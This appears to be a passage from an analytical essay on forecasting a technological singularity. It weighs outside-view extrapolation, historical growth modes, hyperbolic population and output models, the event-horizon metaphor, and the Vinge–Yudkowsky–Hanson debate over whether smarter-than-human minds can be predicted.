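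Yudkowsky replied the next day, in *The Outside View's Domain*, that the method works when the cases have similar causes. One Christmas is much like another, and textbook writers run into the same sorts of delay. He saw no reason to trust the method across processes that work quite differently inside, and warned of the Greek philosophers who drew conclusions about life and death from sleeping and waking. In November, in *The Weak Inside View*, he argued that when the causes themselves are changing, past cases may mislead, and the best anyone can do is think through the causes and draw loose, qualitative conclusions. He did not claim to know how long an intelligence explosion would take or how powerful the result would be.

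His other complaint was that people who take the outside view choose different comparisons and get different answers. In *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter* he called this "reference class tennis". Kurzweil compared the singularity with the past course of Moore's law, which implies that computing stays on its curve. Hanson compared it with farming and industry, which implies that the economy moves to a much faster curve. A commenter compared it with earlier beliefs in the coming of a new world, which had supposedly come true 0% of the time, implying that nothing happens. The historical record does not settle which comparison is right. Defending a choice requires saying which similarities matter, which is a claim about causes.

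Hanson gave a good answer to part of this in a comment under *Surface Analogies and Deep Causes*. He said that he had tried to explain his pattern by deeper causes, and that anyone can dismiss an outside view as a surface similarity. Inside views use more information, so they should be better than outside views, but in practice most are not. In another post, which Yudkowsky quotes, Hanson advised forecasters to test new theories on familiar subjects, where they can check the results, before applying them to a distant future.

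Hanson is right that a causal theory should be shown to work somewhere before we rely on it, and in 2008 the theories about self-improving AI had not been. But his own evidence is about four events with very different causes, spread over some 600 million years, which is a slim basis for statistics. The estimates of r partly meet his demand, since researchers derived them from fields with a record to check. They support Yudkowsky's view that we can reason about the causes, though their wide intervals suggest we should expect little precision.

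### Moore's law and changes of technology

One objection is that some trends have continued even though their causes changed. Moore's law is the usual example, since it has held across many generations of chips and several kinds of hardware. If it continued through those changes, perhaps it could also continue after AI researchers arrive.

Kurzweil seems to have held a view like this in 2001, when Yudkowsky asked him about one of his charts. The chart showed a $1,000 computer matching a human brain and later becoming a billion times as powerful, with progress continuing at the pace human engineers had set. Kurzweil replied that Moore's law would continue because of superintelligent machines. He also seemed to suggest that the difficulty of improving chips might grow as fast as the machines' ability to improve them. Yudkowsky acknowledges that Kurzweil was answering on the spot and may have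 changed his mind since.

Improvements could become harder at exactly the rate needed to keep the trend steady, but that would be a remarkable coincidence. If the difficulty rose later, there would be a burst of progress first. Yudkowsky asks what would happen if the chip designers were minds that ran a million times as fast as a person. They would do a year's thinking in 31 seconds, and in under 21 hours they would experience as much time as passed between the birth of Socrates and the death of Alan Turing. It is hard to believe that they would still need a year and a half to produce the next generation of chips. They might need a good part of it, because factories and experiments would not speed up with their thinking, and Yudkowsky accepts that faster tools and sensors would matter too. The example is a reason not to assume that the old schedule would hold, though it doesn't show what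 the new one would be.

The history of Moore's law also contains too little variety to support the objection. The product changed several times, but human engineers designed every version, at human speed, while companies steadily increased their spending on research. This is good evidence that the trend can hold when the kind of chip changes, but it doesn't show whether the trend would hold if AI replaced the human engineers. A similar trend, in the speed of a single processor, broke down in 2004 even though the number of transistors on a chip kept rising.

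In a note, Yudkowsky also raises the possibility that Intel adjusted its research spending to keep to the schedule the industry expected, though he had no data to test this. If he is right, the curve was smooth partly because Intel wanted it to be, and something similar could happen with AI. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider limiting how far capabilities may rise within a given period. If such a limit worked, AI might stay close to its old trend even after machines had taken over the research, and forecasters would mainly need to predict whether the limit would hold.

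### Extending the relation between research and progress

The more serious objection is that a forecaster can extrapolate the relation between research effort and progress, rather than progress against time, and work out separately how much effort there will be. Economists who accept the Lucas critique similarly recommend looking for relations deep enough to stay the same when the surface ones shift. Chan and colleagues took this approach in the 17-month calculation, applying values of λ and β from years of human research to a future in which AI does the work. If this is legitimate, past data can still help forecasters after the trend itself has failed.

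It is an improvement, but it requires the relation to hold at growth rates far above the few per cent a year at which economists have checked it. The number of US researchers grew 100-fold over seven decades, an average of about 7% a year. An automated workforce that grew 100-fold in two years would be growing by 900% a year.

The workers would also be different, so Lucas's problem would arise again. If thousands of copies of a single AI model tended to have the same ideas, they might duplicate one another's work far more than people do, which would make the forecast too high.

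Yudkowsky gives reasons to expect an error in the other direction. Companies have been able to hire more researchers, but never researchers with brains three times as large or minds ten times as fast. Existing data therefore cover changes in the quantity of research labour, but almost none in its speed or quality, which he thinks matter more. One fast worker can carry out a long series of steps that ten ordinary workers cannot divide among themselves, and no number of chimpanzees could replace a human scientist. His ranking of quality above speed and speed above quantity is an informal judgment, and he admits that he cannot put figures on it.

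Forecasters could check some of this before AI does all the research by re-estimating the relation as AI's share of the work grows. According to Chan and colleagues, forecasters would need figures on how each company divides its research spending among people, computing power for experiments, and computing power to run AI systems as researchers. Some companies voluntarily publish other indicators of automation, but the coverage is uneven, and no law that Chan and colleagues reviewed requires adequate reporting on how companies use AI in their own research.

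## Past changes in growth and earlier predictions of a singularity

Hanson advised learning from earlier sharp changes in the growth rate of the world economy. Estimates of the economy's size go back two million years, though the earliest are close to guesses, and they show that extrapolation can give predictions that are too low or too high. Extending the growth rate of the farming era would have failed to predict the faster growth of the industrial era. Three scientists who assumed that growth would keep accelerating calculated that the human population would become infinite in November 2026.

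### Foraging, farming and industry

Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, described economic history as a few long periods of steady exponential growth, or "growth modes", each far faster than the one before. In a May 2000 revision, he fitted these modes to 54 estimates of world product, the total value of what the world produces. The economist Brad De Long had derived the older estimates mainly from population figures, since income per person changed little for most of history.

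| Mode | Time to double | Growth per year | Became dominant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 224,000 years | 0.0003% | about 2 million BC |
| Farming | 909 years | 0.08% | about 4900 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 12% | about 2020 |

In Hanson's model, the date for industry is so late because the change from farming to industry is slow. He estimated that the actual doubling time when he wrote was roughly 15 years, between the doubling times of the farming and industry modes.

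On Hanson's estimates, a forager who knew the growth rate of her own age exactly and extended it to the end of the farming period would have made a forecast that was too low by a factor of about 190. A forecast for the year 2000 that included farming but not industry would have been too low by a factor of more than 580. Part of that second gap arises because De Long added an extra fourfold rise between 1800 and 2000 to allow for better and more varied goods, as Roodman (2020) notes in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*. Without that adjustment, the forecast would still have been too low by a factor of about 150.

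Hanson then asked what the next growth mode would look like if the pattern continued. He counted three earlier jumps, starting with the one from the growth of animal brains to the spread of foragers. These jumps had shortened the doubling time by factors of about 150, 250 and 140. Dividing the industrial mode's doubling time of 6.3 years by each factor gives a next doubling time of 2.1, 1.3 or 2.3 weeks. If the industrial mode had lasted for as many doublings as foraging or farming, the next mode would already have begun, in 1976 or 1996.

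The figures varied a good deal with the model, despite their apparent precision. Two years earlier, in a mailing-list message titled *Long-Run Growth Trends*, Hanson (1998) had expected the next doubling time to be between one month and four years. The May 2000 paper also contains a second model, a simple sum of four exponentials, which fits the data almost equally well and allows a doubling time anywhere from under three weeks to four years. By December, in a later version of *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (2000) wrote only that history "weakly suggests" another mode within a century, which is about as much as three jumps can support.

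The model has also fitted the present poorly so far. In the model, growth was still rising towards the industrial rate, but on Roodman's figures world product took 19 years to double after 2000.

Hanson's account suggests where a forecaster might look for early signs of a new growth mode. He thinks of a new mode as a small sector that grows at its own fast rate inside the old economy, long before it affects the total. His tentative example is scientific journals, whose number has doubled about every 15 years since 1750. At that time, the world economy took around a century to double.

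Suppose such a sector starts as 0.1% of an economy that otherwise doubles every 909 years. After 75 years it is only 3% of the total, and overall growth has risen from 0.08% to about 0.2% a year, an increase nobody in the eighteenth century could have measured. After 150 years it is nearly half the economy, and overall growth is about 2.3% a year. Someone watching only the total would have had little warning for several generations, although the sector had been growing at the same rate all along.

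### More people, more ideas

According to Ord's summary, the economist Michael Kremer found in 1993 that the growth rate of the human population had been roughly proportional to its size over the last million years.

He explained this as a feedback loop. More people have more ideas, and a good idea can help everyone, because one farmer's use of a better plough does not stop another from copying it. These ideas improve technology, which produces more food. As long as most people live close to subsistence, more food lets more children survive, and the larger population has still more ideas.

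Suppose a population of 200 million grows by 0.1% a year. Under Kremer's rule, the growth rate doubles when the population doubles, so it is 0.2% at 400 million and 0.4% at 800 million. The first doubling takes 500 years, the second 250 and the third 125, so the population would become infinite after a thousand years. This is singular growth, and it can happen without a sudden event such as an industrial revolution.

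Hanson fitted a hyperbola of this kind to his own data but preferred his model of three growth modes. The best-fitting hyperbola reached infinity in 2004 and had an average error of 10%, compared with 1.7% for the three-mode model. The three-mode model has more adjustable parameters and could be expected to fit more closely, so its smaller error is weaker evidence in its favor than it seems.

Whether past growth was a sequence of distinct modes or a continuous acceleration affects what we should expect now. AI Impacts' *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?* points out that if it was a sequence of modes, growth may stay slower for a while than continuous acceleration would imply, then change to a new and much faster mode. If growth accelerates continuously, the long period of steady growth in rich countries needs explaining.

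### The doomsday of 13 November 2026

A hyperbola had already produced a notorious forecast by the time Kremer wrote. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, who worked in electrical engineering at the University of Illinois, collected two dozen estimates of world population since the time of Christ. They fitted this formula:

population = 179 billion ÷ (years left until doomsday)^0.99

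Doomsday was the date on which the population would become infinite. The best estimate was 2026.87, or Friday 13 November 2026, give or take five and a half years. Since the exponent is almost 1, the population roughly doubles each time the number of years left halves.

They suggested that a larger human population might live better and grow faster because people can communicate and work together against a hostile environment. Fruit flies in a bottle, by contrast, compete for food, so crowding slows their growth. The three made their forecast conditional on the population growing as it had for two thousand years, and they used it to argue for limiting births.

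The formula's typical error over those two thousand years was about 7%, which seemed to justify some confidence in it. The forecast also appeared to be getting steadily more accurate. They calculated that Charlemagne could have used the same method to predict the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30.

| Year | Population by the formula | Actual population | Yearly growth by the formula |
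|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion | 1.5% |
| 2000 | 6.9 billion | 6.1 billion | 3.7% |
| 2020 | 27 billion | 7.8 billion | 14% |

The formula predicted population well for more than thirty years. Willms observes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that in 1994, halfway to the predicted doomsday, the population was larger than the formula predicted. The formula's prediction was too high by about an eighth in 2000 and by a factor of more than three by 2020. The doomsday date has now passed, with a little over eight billion people alive.

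Assuming a constant growth rate would have given a more accurate forecast. Someone who started from the true population in 1960 and assumed 1.5% annual growth forever would have predicted a little over seven billion people for 2020. This was partly luck, because actual growth was faster than 1.5% at first and slower later. Still, the constant-rate method worked better for these sixty years, though it would have failed badly before the industrial revolution.

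The formula failed because people began having fewer children. The global fertility rate fell from 4.97 children per woman in the early 1950s to 2.47 in the late 2010s, according to United Nations figures Roodman cites. One leading explanation, which he takes from the economist Oded Galor, is that advancing technology made education more valuable, so parents had fewer children and spent more on each. If so, technology helped raise population growth for thousands of years and then began to lower it. The last link in the loop, from more output to more people, had weakened or even reversed.

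Von Foerster and his colleagues came close to foreseeing this. They wrote that the birth rate would have to fall by about half to hold the population steady, with families of slightly more than two children. They expected this to require a deliberate system of control that would be extraordinarily difficult to set up. Fertility did halve, but in most countries it did so without any such system. They gave an error bar only for their curve, but their guess about which cause would matter was much better.

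More people still produce more ideas, and more ideas still raise output, but higher output no longer leads to more births. Davidson (2021) argues in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* that this change can explain why income per person in the leading economies has grown at a constant rate for the last 150 years, even though world output has accelerated over the last ten thousand. The post *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* explains that when ideas get harder to find, a steadily growing population can sustain only steady progress, but progress can accelerate if more output also leads to more people.

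### Infinity in 2047

Later researchers turned from population to world product, which kept rising quickly while birth rates fell. In 2001 Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette fitted hyperbolas to both. Roodman quotes their view that singularities do not exist in reality but "foreshadow an important transition or change of regime". On this reading, the old pattern must end by the predicted date, such as 2026. The population forecast fits this reading, since birth rates began to fall decades before that date. However, no one could have worked out from the date alone that the change would be a fall in birth rates, when it would begin, or that growth would slow so gently.

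Roodman's own model, from 2020, accounts for chance more carefully. In its equation, the growth rate of world product is proportional to the level of world product raised to a power B. Growth is exponential if B is zero, but if B is above zero, output becomes infinite in a finite time. Kremer's estimates of B for population were 1 or a little higher. Roodman estimates a B of 0.55 for world product since 10,000 BC, which means that each doubling of output raises its growth rate by about 46%. He adds random shocks because a plague or a bad climate might delay an invention by centuries, so the model gives a range of possible dates for infinite output instead of one.

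| Data | Median year of infinite output |
|---|---|
| World product since 10,000 BC, preferred version | 2047 |
| The same, from 1 million BC | 2041 |
| The same, from 1 million BC, with yearly data after 1950 | 2060 |
| Preferred version, with data only to 2000 | 2031 |
| De Long's figures since 10,000 BC, with data only to 2000 | 2022 |

One of these dates has already passed. In the fourth row, Roodman's preferred model predicts infinite output in 2031 when fitted to data up to 2000, and in 2047 when fitted to data up to 2019. The predicted date moved 16 years later over those 19 years because the economy did not accelerate as the model predicted. When Roodman applied the model to population alone, the median date was 2175.

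Roodman does not believe that output will become infinite, and he acknowledges several flaws in the model. Growth was faster between 1820 and 1913 than the model implies, and since 1960 it has fallen further and further behind the model's predictions. The model is even worse at explaining income per person, which reaches infinity before 6600 BC in its typical simulated history. It also leaves out limits on energy and materials. When he let economic activity use up natural resources in a related simulation, output rose steeply and then collapsed to nothing.

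Roodman still thinks the exercise is informative, because steady growth is hard to explain. Standard economic models produce it only when the modeller assumes that something outside the model, such as population or technology, grows at a steady rate. In a model where the economy produces all of its own inputs, growth almost always speeds up or dies away. This makes the United States puzzling, because its income per person has grown by an average of 1.7% a year since 1820, even though its population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s. Roodman concludes that the world economy is less stable than the last two centuries suggest. It might grow enormously, with AI as the most plausible cause, or it might collapse.

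This claim is weaker and more believable than the prediction of 2047. The model's failure since 1960 is good evidence against its timing, but it does not justify assuming that growth will stay as it is.

### Doubts about the early data

All of these fits to the distant past depend on numbers nobody measured at the time. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel (2020) traced Kremer's population estimates for 10,000 BC to 400 BC to "a single speculative paragraph" in a book published decades earlier. He also looked at archaeological evidence, such as radiocarbon dates, that he believed economists had not used before. If anything, the most reliable of these data sets were slightly at odds with hyperbolic growth.

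Garfinkel accepts that growth rose sharply in the centuries around the industrial revolution, but he argues that a single transition from one kind of economy to another explains the rise at least as well as an acceleration under way since the first farmers. He is not confident in that explanation either, and he thinks we know very little about growth before modern times.

A calculation in Paul Christiano's reply shows how much the evidence for accelerating growth depends on the estimate of the world's population in AD 1. If the population grew fivefold between AD 1 and 1700, the same growth rate over the previous 10,000 years would have multiplied it by about 13,000. That is far too much, so growth must have sped up at some point. But if the population in AD 1 was larger than the standard estimate, and only doubled by 1500, constant growth would imply a hundredfold rise over the previous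 10,000 years. That is quite plausible, so the evidence of acceleration disappears. Christiano agrees that the figure for AD 1 could easily be wrong by that much.

He still prefers continuous acceleration. Three modes need more parameters than one accelerating curve, and he thinks they fit very badly after 1500, the only period with reasonably good data. Garfinkel answers that there is no reason to expect a clean curve during a transition. The spread of American crops such as potatoes and maize may also have given population growth a one-off boost just after 1500. Foraging, farming and industrial societies worked so differently that he would be surprised if one simple equation described all three.

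Roodman also objected, in a comment under *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity*, that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether the growth rate was proportional to the size of the economy, which means a B of 1, even though any B above zero leads to a singularity if it continues. The objection is fair, but the early data can't settle whether B was above zero either. Garfinkel's own estimate of B for population up to 1700 ranged from about −0.2 to 0.5, which includes both steady growth and moderate acceleration, and he doesn't trust the data enough to rely on even that range.

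Roodman had also checked whether errors in the early figures would change his date. He scaled the oldest ones down by almost two-thirds, and then up by a factor of 2.7, with smaller changes to more recent ones. The median moved only to 2050 or 2043. This suggests that errors in the same direction would change the date little, but the test does not cover the case in Christiano's calculation, where one figure is wrong and its neighbours are right. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, which uses the accelerating pattern in its own arguments about AI, calls the data a "reasonable (though ambiguous) fit", and the data probably can't support a stronger claim.

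### How the feedback explains both failures

The two kinds of extrapolation failed for related reasons. A constant-rate forecast from the farming era left out the feedback in which more people produce more ideas, and those ideas support more people. According to Kremer, this feedback had been operating all along and was growing stronger, while Garfinkel suggests that a new one may have started. He describes the economic historian Robert Allen's version, in which trade raised wages in England, and high wages and cheap coal made it profitable to invent labour-saving machines, which eventually made growth self-sustaining. The hyperbolic forecast of 1960 included the older feedback but relied on it staying as strong, and falling birth rates weakened it.

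These explanations are easier to give in hindsight. Economists still disagree about what caused the industrial revolution, and in 1960 nobody could have predicted the coming fall in births from a chart of total population. Even a forecaster who studies the causes of growth as well as the trend may miss the decisive cause.

In rich countries, extra income no longer leads to more children, so the link from output to population has largely gone. Automated research would restore it, because a company could turn extra income into extra researchers by buying computers, without waiting the twenty years or more that it takes to raise and educate a person. But the population case is also a warning that a feedback loop can operate for thousands of years and then lose one of its links within a generation.

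Christiano sums up the evidence from past growth for a coming take-off as "maybe, maybe not". He still considers this an important change from assuming that the future will be like the recent past. He bases any more definite view on what is happening in the technology itself.

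## The comparison with an event horizon

Writers who make the opacity claim often illustrate it with a black hole, which can make a limit on foresight sound like a law of physics. Some mean the centre of the black hole, others mean its edge, and several slip between the two.

### The centre and the edge of a black hole

A black hole is a region where gravity is so strong that light cannot get out. General relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, gives an infinite density at the black hole's centre, which physicists call a singularity. Most physicists take the infinity as a sign that the theory fails there, and they expect a theory combining gravity with quantum mechanics would describe what happens.

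The event horizon is the boundary of the region. For a black hole with the mass of the Sun, it would be about three kilometres from the centre. Light and matter can cross it inwards, but no signal comes back. An astronaut falling into a very large black hole would notice nothing special as she crossed, and she could not detect the crossing with any experiment inside her capsule. Someone watching from far away would never see her cross, because her image would slow down, redden and fade.

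The universe also has a cosmological horizon, because its expansion is speeding up. Light that leaves a galaxy today will never reach Earth if the galaxy is more than roughly 16 billion light years away. Nothing marks this boundary in space, and astronomers in another galaxy would have a different horizon, centred on themselves.

Vinge's 1983 comparison was with "the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole" (quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction), but most later writers have preferred the event horizon. In *The Singularity*, Brand (1999) correctly explains both the singularity and the horizon, and quotes the physicist Stephen Hawking, who wrote that prediction would break down at the singularity. Yet he places the unknowable decades of the human future "beyond the imagined event horizon". Kelly's essay *The Singularity Is Always Near* (2006) uses "singularity" to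 mean crossing the boundary itself. MIRI's post named Vinge's own school of thought after the event horizon.

The two images support different conclusions. At the centre, a theory fails, but a better one might succeed. This is close to the trend claim and to Vinge's later statement that old models must be discarded. At the horizon, the outside observer's theory may be perfectly good, but she still receives no signal from the other side, which seems closer to the opacity claim.

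### Blocked signals and fading forecasts

An event horizon blocks only signals, limiting what an observer can see from where she is. Forecasters have never been able to see the future, but they can infer a lot about it from what they know now. A railway timetable, for example, is a fairly good guide to next Tuesday's trains. To support the opacity claim, the comparison would have to show that inference fails at some boundary.

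A physical horizon also blocks signals completely, whereas forecasts usually get worse gradually. Suppose a forecaster knows only that some measure will grow by between 20% and 50% a year. After one year, her highest estimate is 1.25 times her lowest. After five years it is about three times as high, after ten years nine times, and after twenty years nearly ninety times. The twenty-year forecast is useless for most purposes, but there is no particular year when the forecasts stop being useful.

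An intelligence explosion would make forecasts lose accuracy faster. In the 17-month calculation, the first four doublings of software quality take 12.5 months, but the sixth through ninth take only 3.2. A forecaster who could always predict four doublings ahead would at first be able to predict about a year ahead, but only about three months ahead after the fifth doubling. This would be a serious problem for a parliament that needs a year to pass a law, though she could still say something about the next three months.

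People will also live through the period in question, so the cosmological horizon is a somewhat better comparison than a black hole's. Forecasters in 2026 and 2036 can each see some distance past their own date, much as astronomers in different galaxies each have a horizon around them. However, light that leaves a galaxy beyond the cosmological horizon today will never reach us, whereas people can learn about 2036 by waiting. The horizon at sea is a better comparison still, because it moves ahead of the sailor and new things come into view as she travels.

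Kelly makes a stronger claim, that the technological singularity is "a traveling mirage". If a quantity doubles every two years, a chart scaled to its latest value looks almost flat for most of its length and nearly vertical at the end, whatever year the chart stops. Someone drawing the chart in 1800 would have thought the singularity was just arriving, and so would someone drawing it today. The blog post *The event horizon is near* makes a similar point about black holes. To an observer falling in, the horizon always seems to be further down.

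Kelly is right about exponential growth, which has no special date. His argument does not work for singular growth, because a hyperbola that reaches infinity in year 6 does so whether the chart stops in year 2 or year 4. So whether the singularity is a mirage depends on which kind of growth is happening, and that is hard to tell from a finite record.

### Crossing without a sign, and no way back

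Writers also use the horizon to suggest that people could cross the decisive point without noticing. Kelly thinks this is bound to happen. He imagines a caveman who tells his friends that they are all talking, and whose friends ignore the remark. In Kelly's view, language changed everything, but the people who acquired it saw only small steps, and only their descendants could see the break.

This may be true of language, though nobody recorded how language began. It is less convincing for AI research, because people are watching for the change and can partly measure it. Unlike an astronaut, who cannot detect an event horizon even in principle, a company can check, at least roughly, whether its models are improving faster than they did two years ago, as METR did at Anthropic. Vinge expected visible signs in the years before the singularity, such as machines taking over increasingly high-level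 work, although he thought the final event might surprise even the researchers who caused it.

The comparison also suggests that there is no way back. In physics this follows from the geometry of space and time, but Vinge's reason was political. He argued that every advance in automation brings such a large economic and military advantage that a government which forbids it only ensures that somebody else gets there first. He could be wrong, since governments might agree on limits and enforce them. He also wrote that "we are the initiators", and compared people to someone who sets off an avalanche with a small push. He argued that they can still choose the starting conditions, although he admitted that the right push may not be obvious. People would need to know something about what would follow to have a reason to prefer one push to another.

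An irreversible event can still be predictable. An engineer who demolishes a bridge cannot put it back, but she knows what the river will look like afterwards. Irreversibility and unpredictability go together at an event horizon, and the comparison encourages people to assume that they also go together in history.

### What could someone in 1700 have foreseen about 1900?

The two centuries after 1700 brought more change than any two before them, so they are a reasonable test of whether history has event horizons. The test can start from the viewpoint of a well-informed person in London in 1700.

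Some of her forecasts could have been excellent. With the astronomy of the day, she could have predicted the solar eclipse of May 1900. She could also have said with confidence that people would still grow grain, marry, pay taxes and fight wars, and that London would still be a port on the Thames.

She could have partly guessed some other developments. Thomas Savery had patented a steam-driven pump in 1698, and England already burned a lot of coal. She might have expected better pumps and deeper mines, and a bold thinker might have wondered what else steam could move. But she could hardly have predicted a national railway network with timetables. The electric telegraph would have been even harder to predict, because nobody had a steady source of electric current until Alessandro Volta built his battery in 1800.

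In 1696 Gregory King, one of the first people to estimate England's population carefully, put it at 5.5 million, including Wales. He expected it to double in about 600 years, reaching 11 million around 2300, which implies about seven million in 1900. The population passed 11 million in the 1810s, and the 1901 census counted more than 32 million, over four times what his forecast implied. King had reasoned sensibly from the slow growth of earlier centuries, but the growth of an industrial economy made his forecast far too low.

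This example supports the trend claim but counts against the opacity claim. King's extrapolation failed, but he could still predict some things about 1900 to the day, others vaguely and others not at all. The world of 1900 also became gradually easier to foresee. Somebody in 1800 knew about James Watt's steam engine and Volta's battery, and somebody in 1850 had travelled by train and sent telegrams.

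This account probably overstates how much the Londoner could have foreseen, because it is easier to sort the foreseeable from the unforeseeable when one knows what happened. A defender of Vinge could also object that people no cleverer than King made all the changes. The case therefore tests whether rapid change alone makes the future unforeseeable, but not whether smarter minds would.

### Kurzweil's reply

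Kurzweil accepts the comparison with a horizon but denies that it makes the future unknowable. In the epilogue to *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he points out that physicists draw conclusions about the inside of black holes without having been there, and argues that people can likewise reason their way to "meaningful insights" about life after the singularity. He repeats the argument in his reply to Kelly, *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’* (2006), where he writes that the metaphor refers to the horizon and has nothing to do with infinity, and that seeing past the horizon is "difficult rather than impossible".

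His argument works against the claim that a blocked view rules out knowledge. But physicists can reason about the inside of a black hole only because they have a theory they have tested outside it, and because that theory gives no reason to expect different laws just past the horizon. A forecaster would need something comparable, a relation that holds both before and after superhuman minds arrive.

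The laws of physics are the best candidate, and Kurzweil uses them to estimate that a one-kilogram computer could perform at most about 10^42 calculations per second, and that the whole universe could support about 10^90. If the estimates are right, these limits apply to a superhuman mind as much as to a person, but they can't be used to predict what such a mind would do with its computing power. Kurzweil asks how brains limited to between 10^16 and 10^19 calculations per second could imagine the thoughts of a civilisation capable of 10^60, and his analogy provides no answer.

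The physicists also can't extend their reasoning to the centre of the black hole, where their theory fails, and Vinge based his comparison on the centre. If the arrival of smarter minds changes the rules, as Vinge believed, knowing the old rules helps less than Kurzweil suggests.

Kurzweil added that information may escape from a black hole in the faint radiation that Hawking predicted. Physicists still argue about how this would work, but the answer doesn't affect the comparison, because nothing similar carries information back to us from the future.

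In the same reply, he agreed with Kelly that the singularity is not a discrete event, but wrote that smooth growth can still transform the world. When the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, grew from 10,000 connected computers to 20,000 in a year, only a few thousand scientists cared, but the same doubling from 10 million affected almost everyone. This is a sensible account of exponential growth, but a horizon is a sharp boundary, so it is an odd image for him to keep.

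### Altman and Musk

In June 2025, Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, wrote in his post *The Gentle Singularity*, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." He did not explain what the horizon was. Fortune (2025) took it to be the point at which AI begins to improve itself. That reading fits the rest of the post, where Altman describes researchers using AI to build better AI as "a larval version of recursive self-improvement".

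Altman plainly thought that parts of the future could still be predicted. He expected that systems able to work out new insights would probably arrive in 2026, and that robots able to do tasks in the physical world might arrive in 2027. He described progress as "one smooth curve" and most of the path ahead as "lit", though he found it hard to imagine what people would have discovered by 2035. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. If the solution holds up, his forecast for 2026 was correct, even though he made it after what he called the event horizon.

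*Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that by July 2026 Altman was saying on a podcast that "we are now, like, in the singularity". The article contrasts his gradual transformation with Kurzweil's version, which it describes as an unmistakable break after which progress becomes impossible to predict. That description is closer to the strong form of Vinge's view. Kurzweil himself, like Altman, describes a smooth curve.

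Elon Musk, who runs xAI, used the word "singularity" in several ways within a few weeks in early 2026. He declared in posts that "we have entered the Singularity" and that 2026 was its year (Electrek, 2026). In a January podcast, he called it a point of no return and compared it to an event horizon (LaPresse, 2026). At the end of the month, he described a social network for AI agents as "just the very early stages of the singularity" (Fortune, 2026). He told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel that people would find themselves in the singularity and still have "a long way to go". By then he seems to have meant a period of time, since a horizon has no early stages.

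Musk has also used the word in something like Vinge's sense. According to the investment platform Longport, he explained that the name refers to how hard it is to predict what will happen. He also predicted there that AI will improve itself without human help by the end of the following year at the latest, and that prices will fall. His earlier prediction of human-level AI by 2025, reported by Electrek, is a reason for caution about such dates.

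In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus complains that, as far as he knows, none of the executives who announce the singularity has defined it. This is a little unfair to Musk, who has offered at least two different explanations. Marcus also considers another meaning, a moment when people can no longer look ahead, and he doubts that the world has reached it. Altman and Musk seem to agree, since they still give dates for what they expect to happen.

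## Whether people can predict minds smarter than their own

The opacity claim depends on premise 4, that people cannot foresee what much smarter agents will do. We have no direct historical test of this premise, because people have never had to deal with minds far more capable than their own. Both sides have instead relied mostly on examples from animals and chess.

### The story nobody could write

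In 1966 Vinge published "Bookworm, Run!", a story about a chimpanzee that becomes far more intelligent through a link to a computer. He never wrote the obvious sequel, about the first human to get the same treatment, but he once tried something similar and sent it to John Campbell, the editor of the magazine *Analog*. Campbell's rejection letter began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge recalled the letter in a passage that appears in Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an article from a wiki on AI alignment, and concluded that extrapolation breaks down whenever a writer considers an intelligence greater than his own.

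A novelist can to some extent portray a character smarter than themselves by spending a month on a reply that the character makes in a second. The character then thinks faster than the novelist, but still has only ideas that the novelist could have. Vinge's 1993 essay made a similar distinction between "weak superhumanity", a human-like mind running at high speed, and "strong superhumanity", which he thought would be profoundly different. He asked whether running a dog's mind very fast, for a thousand years of dog life, would produce any human insight.

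Vinge's main argument in the essay also compares people with animals. Animals can adapt and invent, but often no faster than natural selection works. People can try out possibilities in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does. He expected that machines running such simulations much faster still would open a gap as wide as the one between people and the lower animals. On this view, people would be as unable to foresee what a superhuman mind will do as a goldfish is to understand its owner.

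The usual version of the argument comes from Yudkowsky's 2007 summary, written for MIRI, of Vinge's school of thought. It uses the example of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Anyone who could always predict Deep Blue's next move could play as well as Deep Blue by making the predicted move. So someone who plays worse than Deep Blue cannot always predict its moves.

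This is a good argument about exact moves, with two qualifications. First, the obstacle is practical. A patient person could follow the program's instructions by hand and get the right move without being any good at chess, but Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second. At one position a second, she would need more than six years to match a second of its work. Second, as Arbital mentions, the best play in a very simple domain may already be known, as in noughts and crosses, where no intelligence can win by surprising a competent player.

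The argument also applies to whoever builds the smarter mind. Deep Blue's programmers could no longer foresee its moves once they had made it better at chess than they were. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* extends this to an AI that designs its own successor and has to approve the design without knowing exactly what the successor will do. In an intelligence explosion, each system that designs a smarter one would therefore face some version of the difficulty people now have in predicting smarter minds.

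### The 1998 exchange

Vinge's critics put their objections to him directly in 1998. *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* describes how Hanson invited 34 people to comment on the idea. Thirteen did, Vinge replied to each, and a two-week public discussion followed on the Extropians mailing list, whose members were interested in radical technological change.

Yudkowsky, then still a teenager, defended unpredictability most strongly. He argued that people use evolution, everyday physics and game theory to imagine the future, and that none of these would be a reliable guide after the singularity. He answered the question of what life would be like afterwards with "Mu", a Zen reply that rejects the question. Yet in the same comment he boldly predicted that superintelligences would turn the Earth and the Sun into computing elements, and that they would discover moral truth, if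 there is any, and act on it.

Hanson, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the physicist Michael Nielsen and a student, Damien Sullivan, took the other side. Bostrom called unpredictability a very strong claim, because it means that people know little about the world after a singularity and cannot learn more. He added that if the claim were true, nobody would have a reason to try to make the singularity go well. He thought it unfortunate that some people had made unpredictability part of the definition of a singularity.

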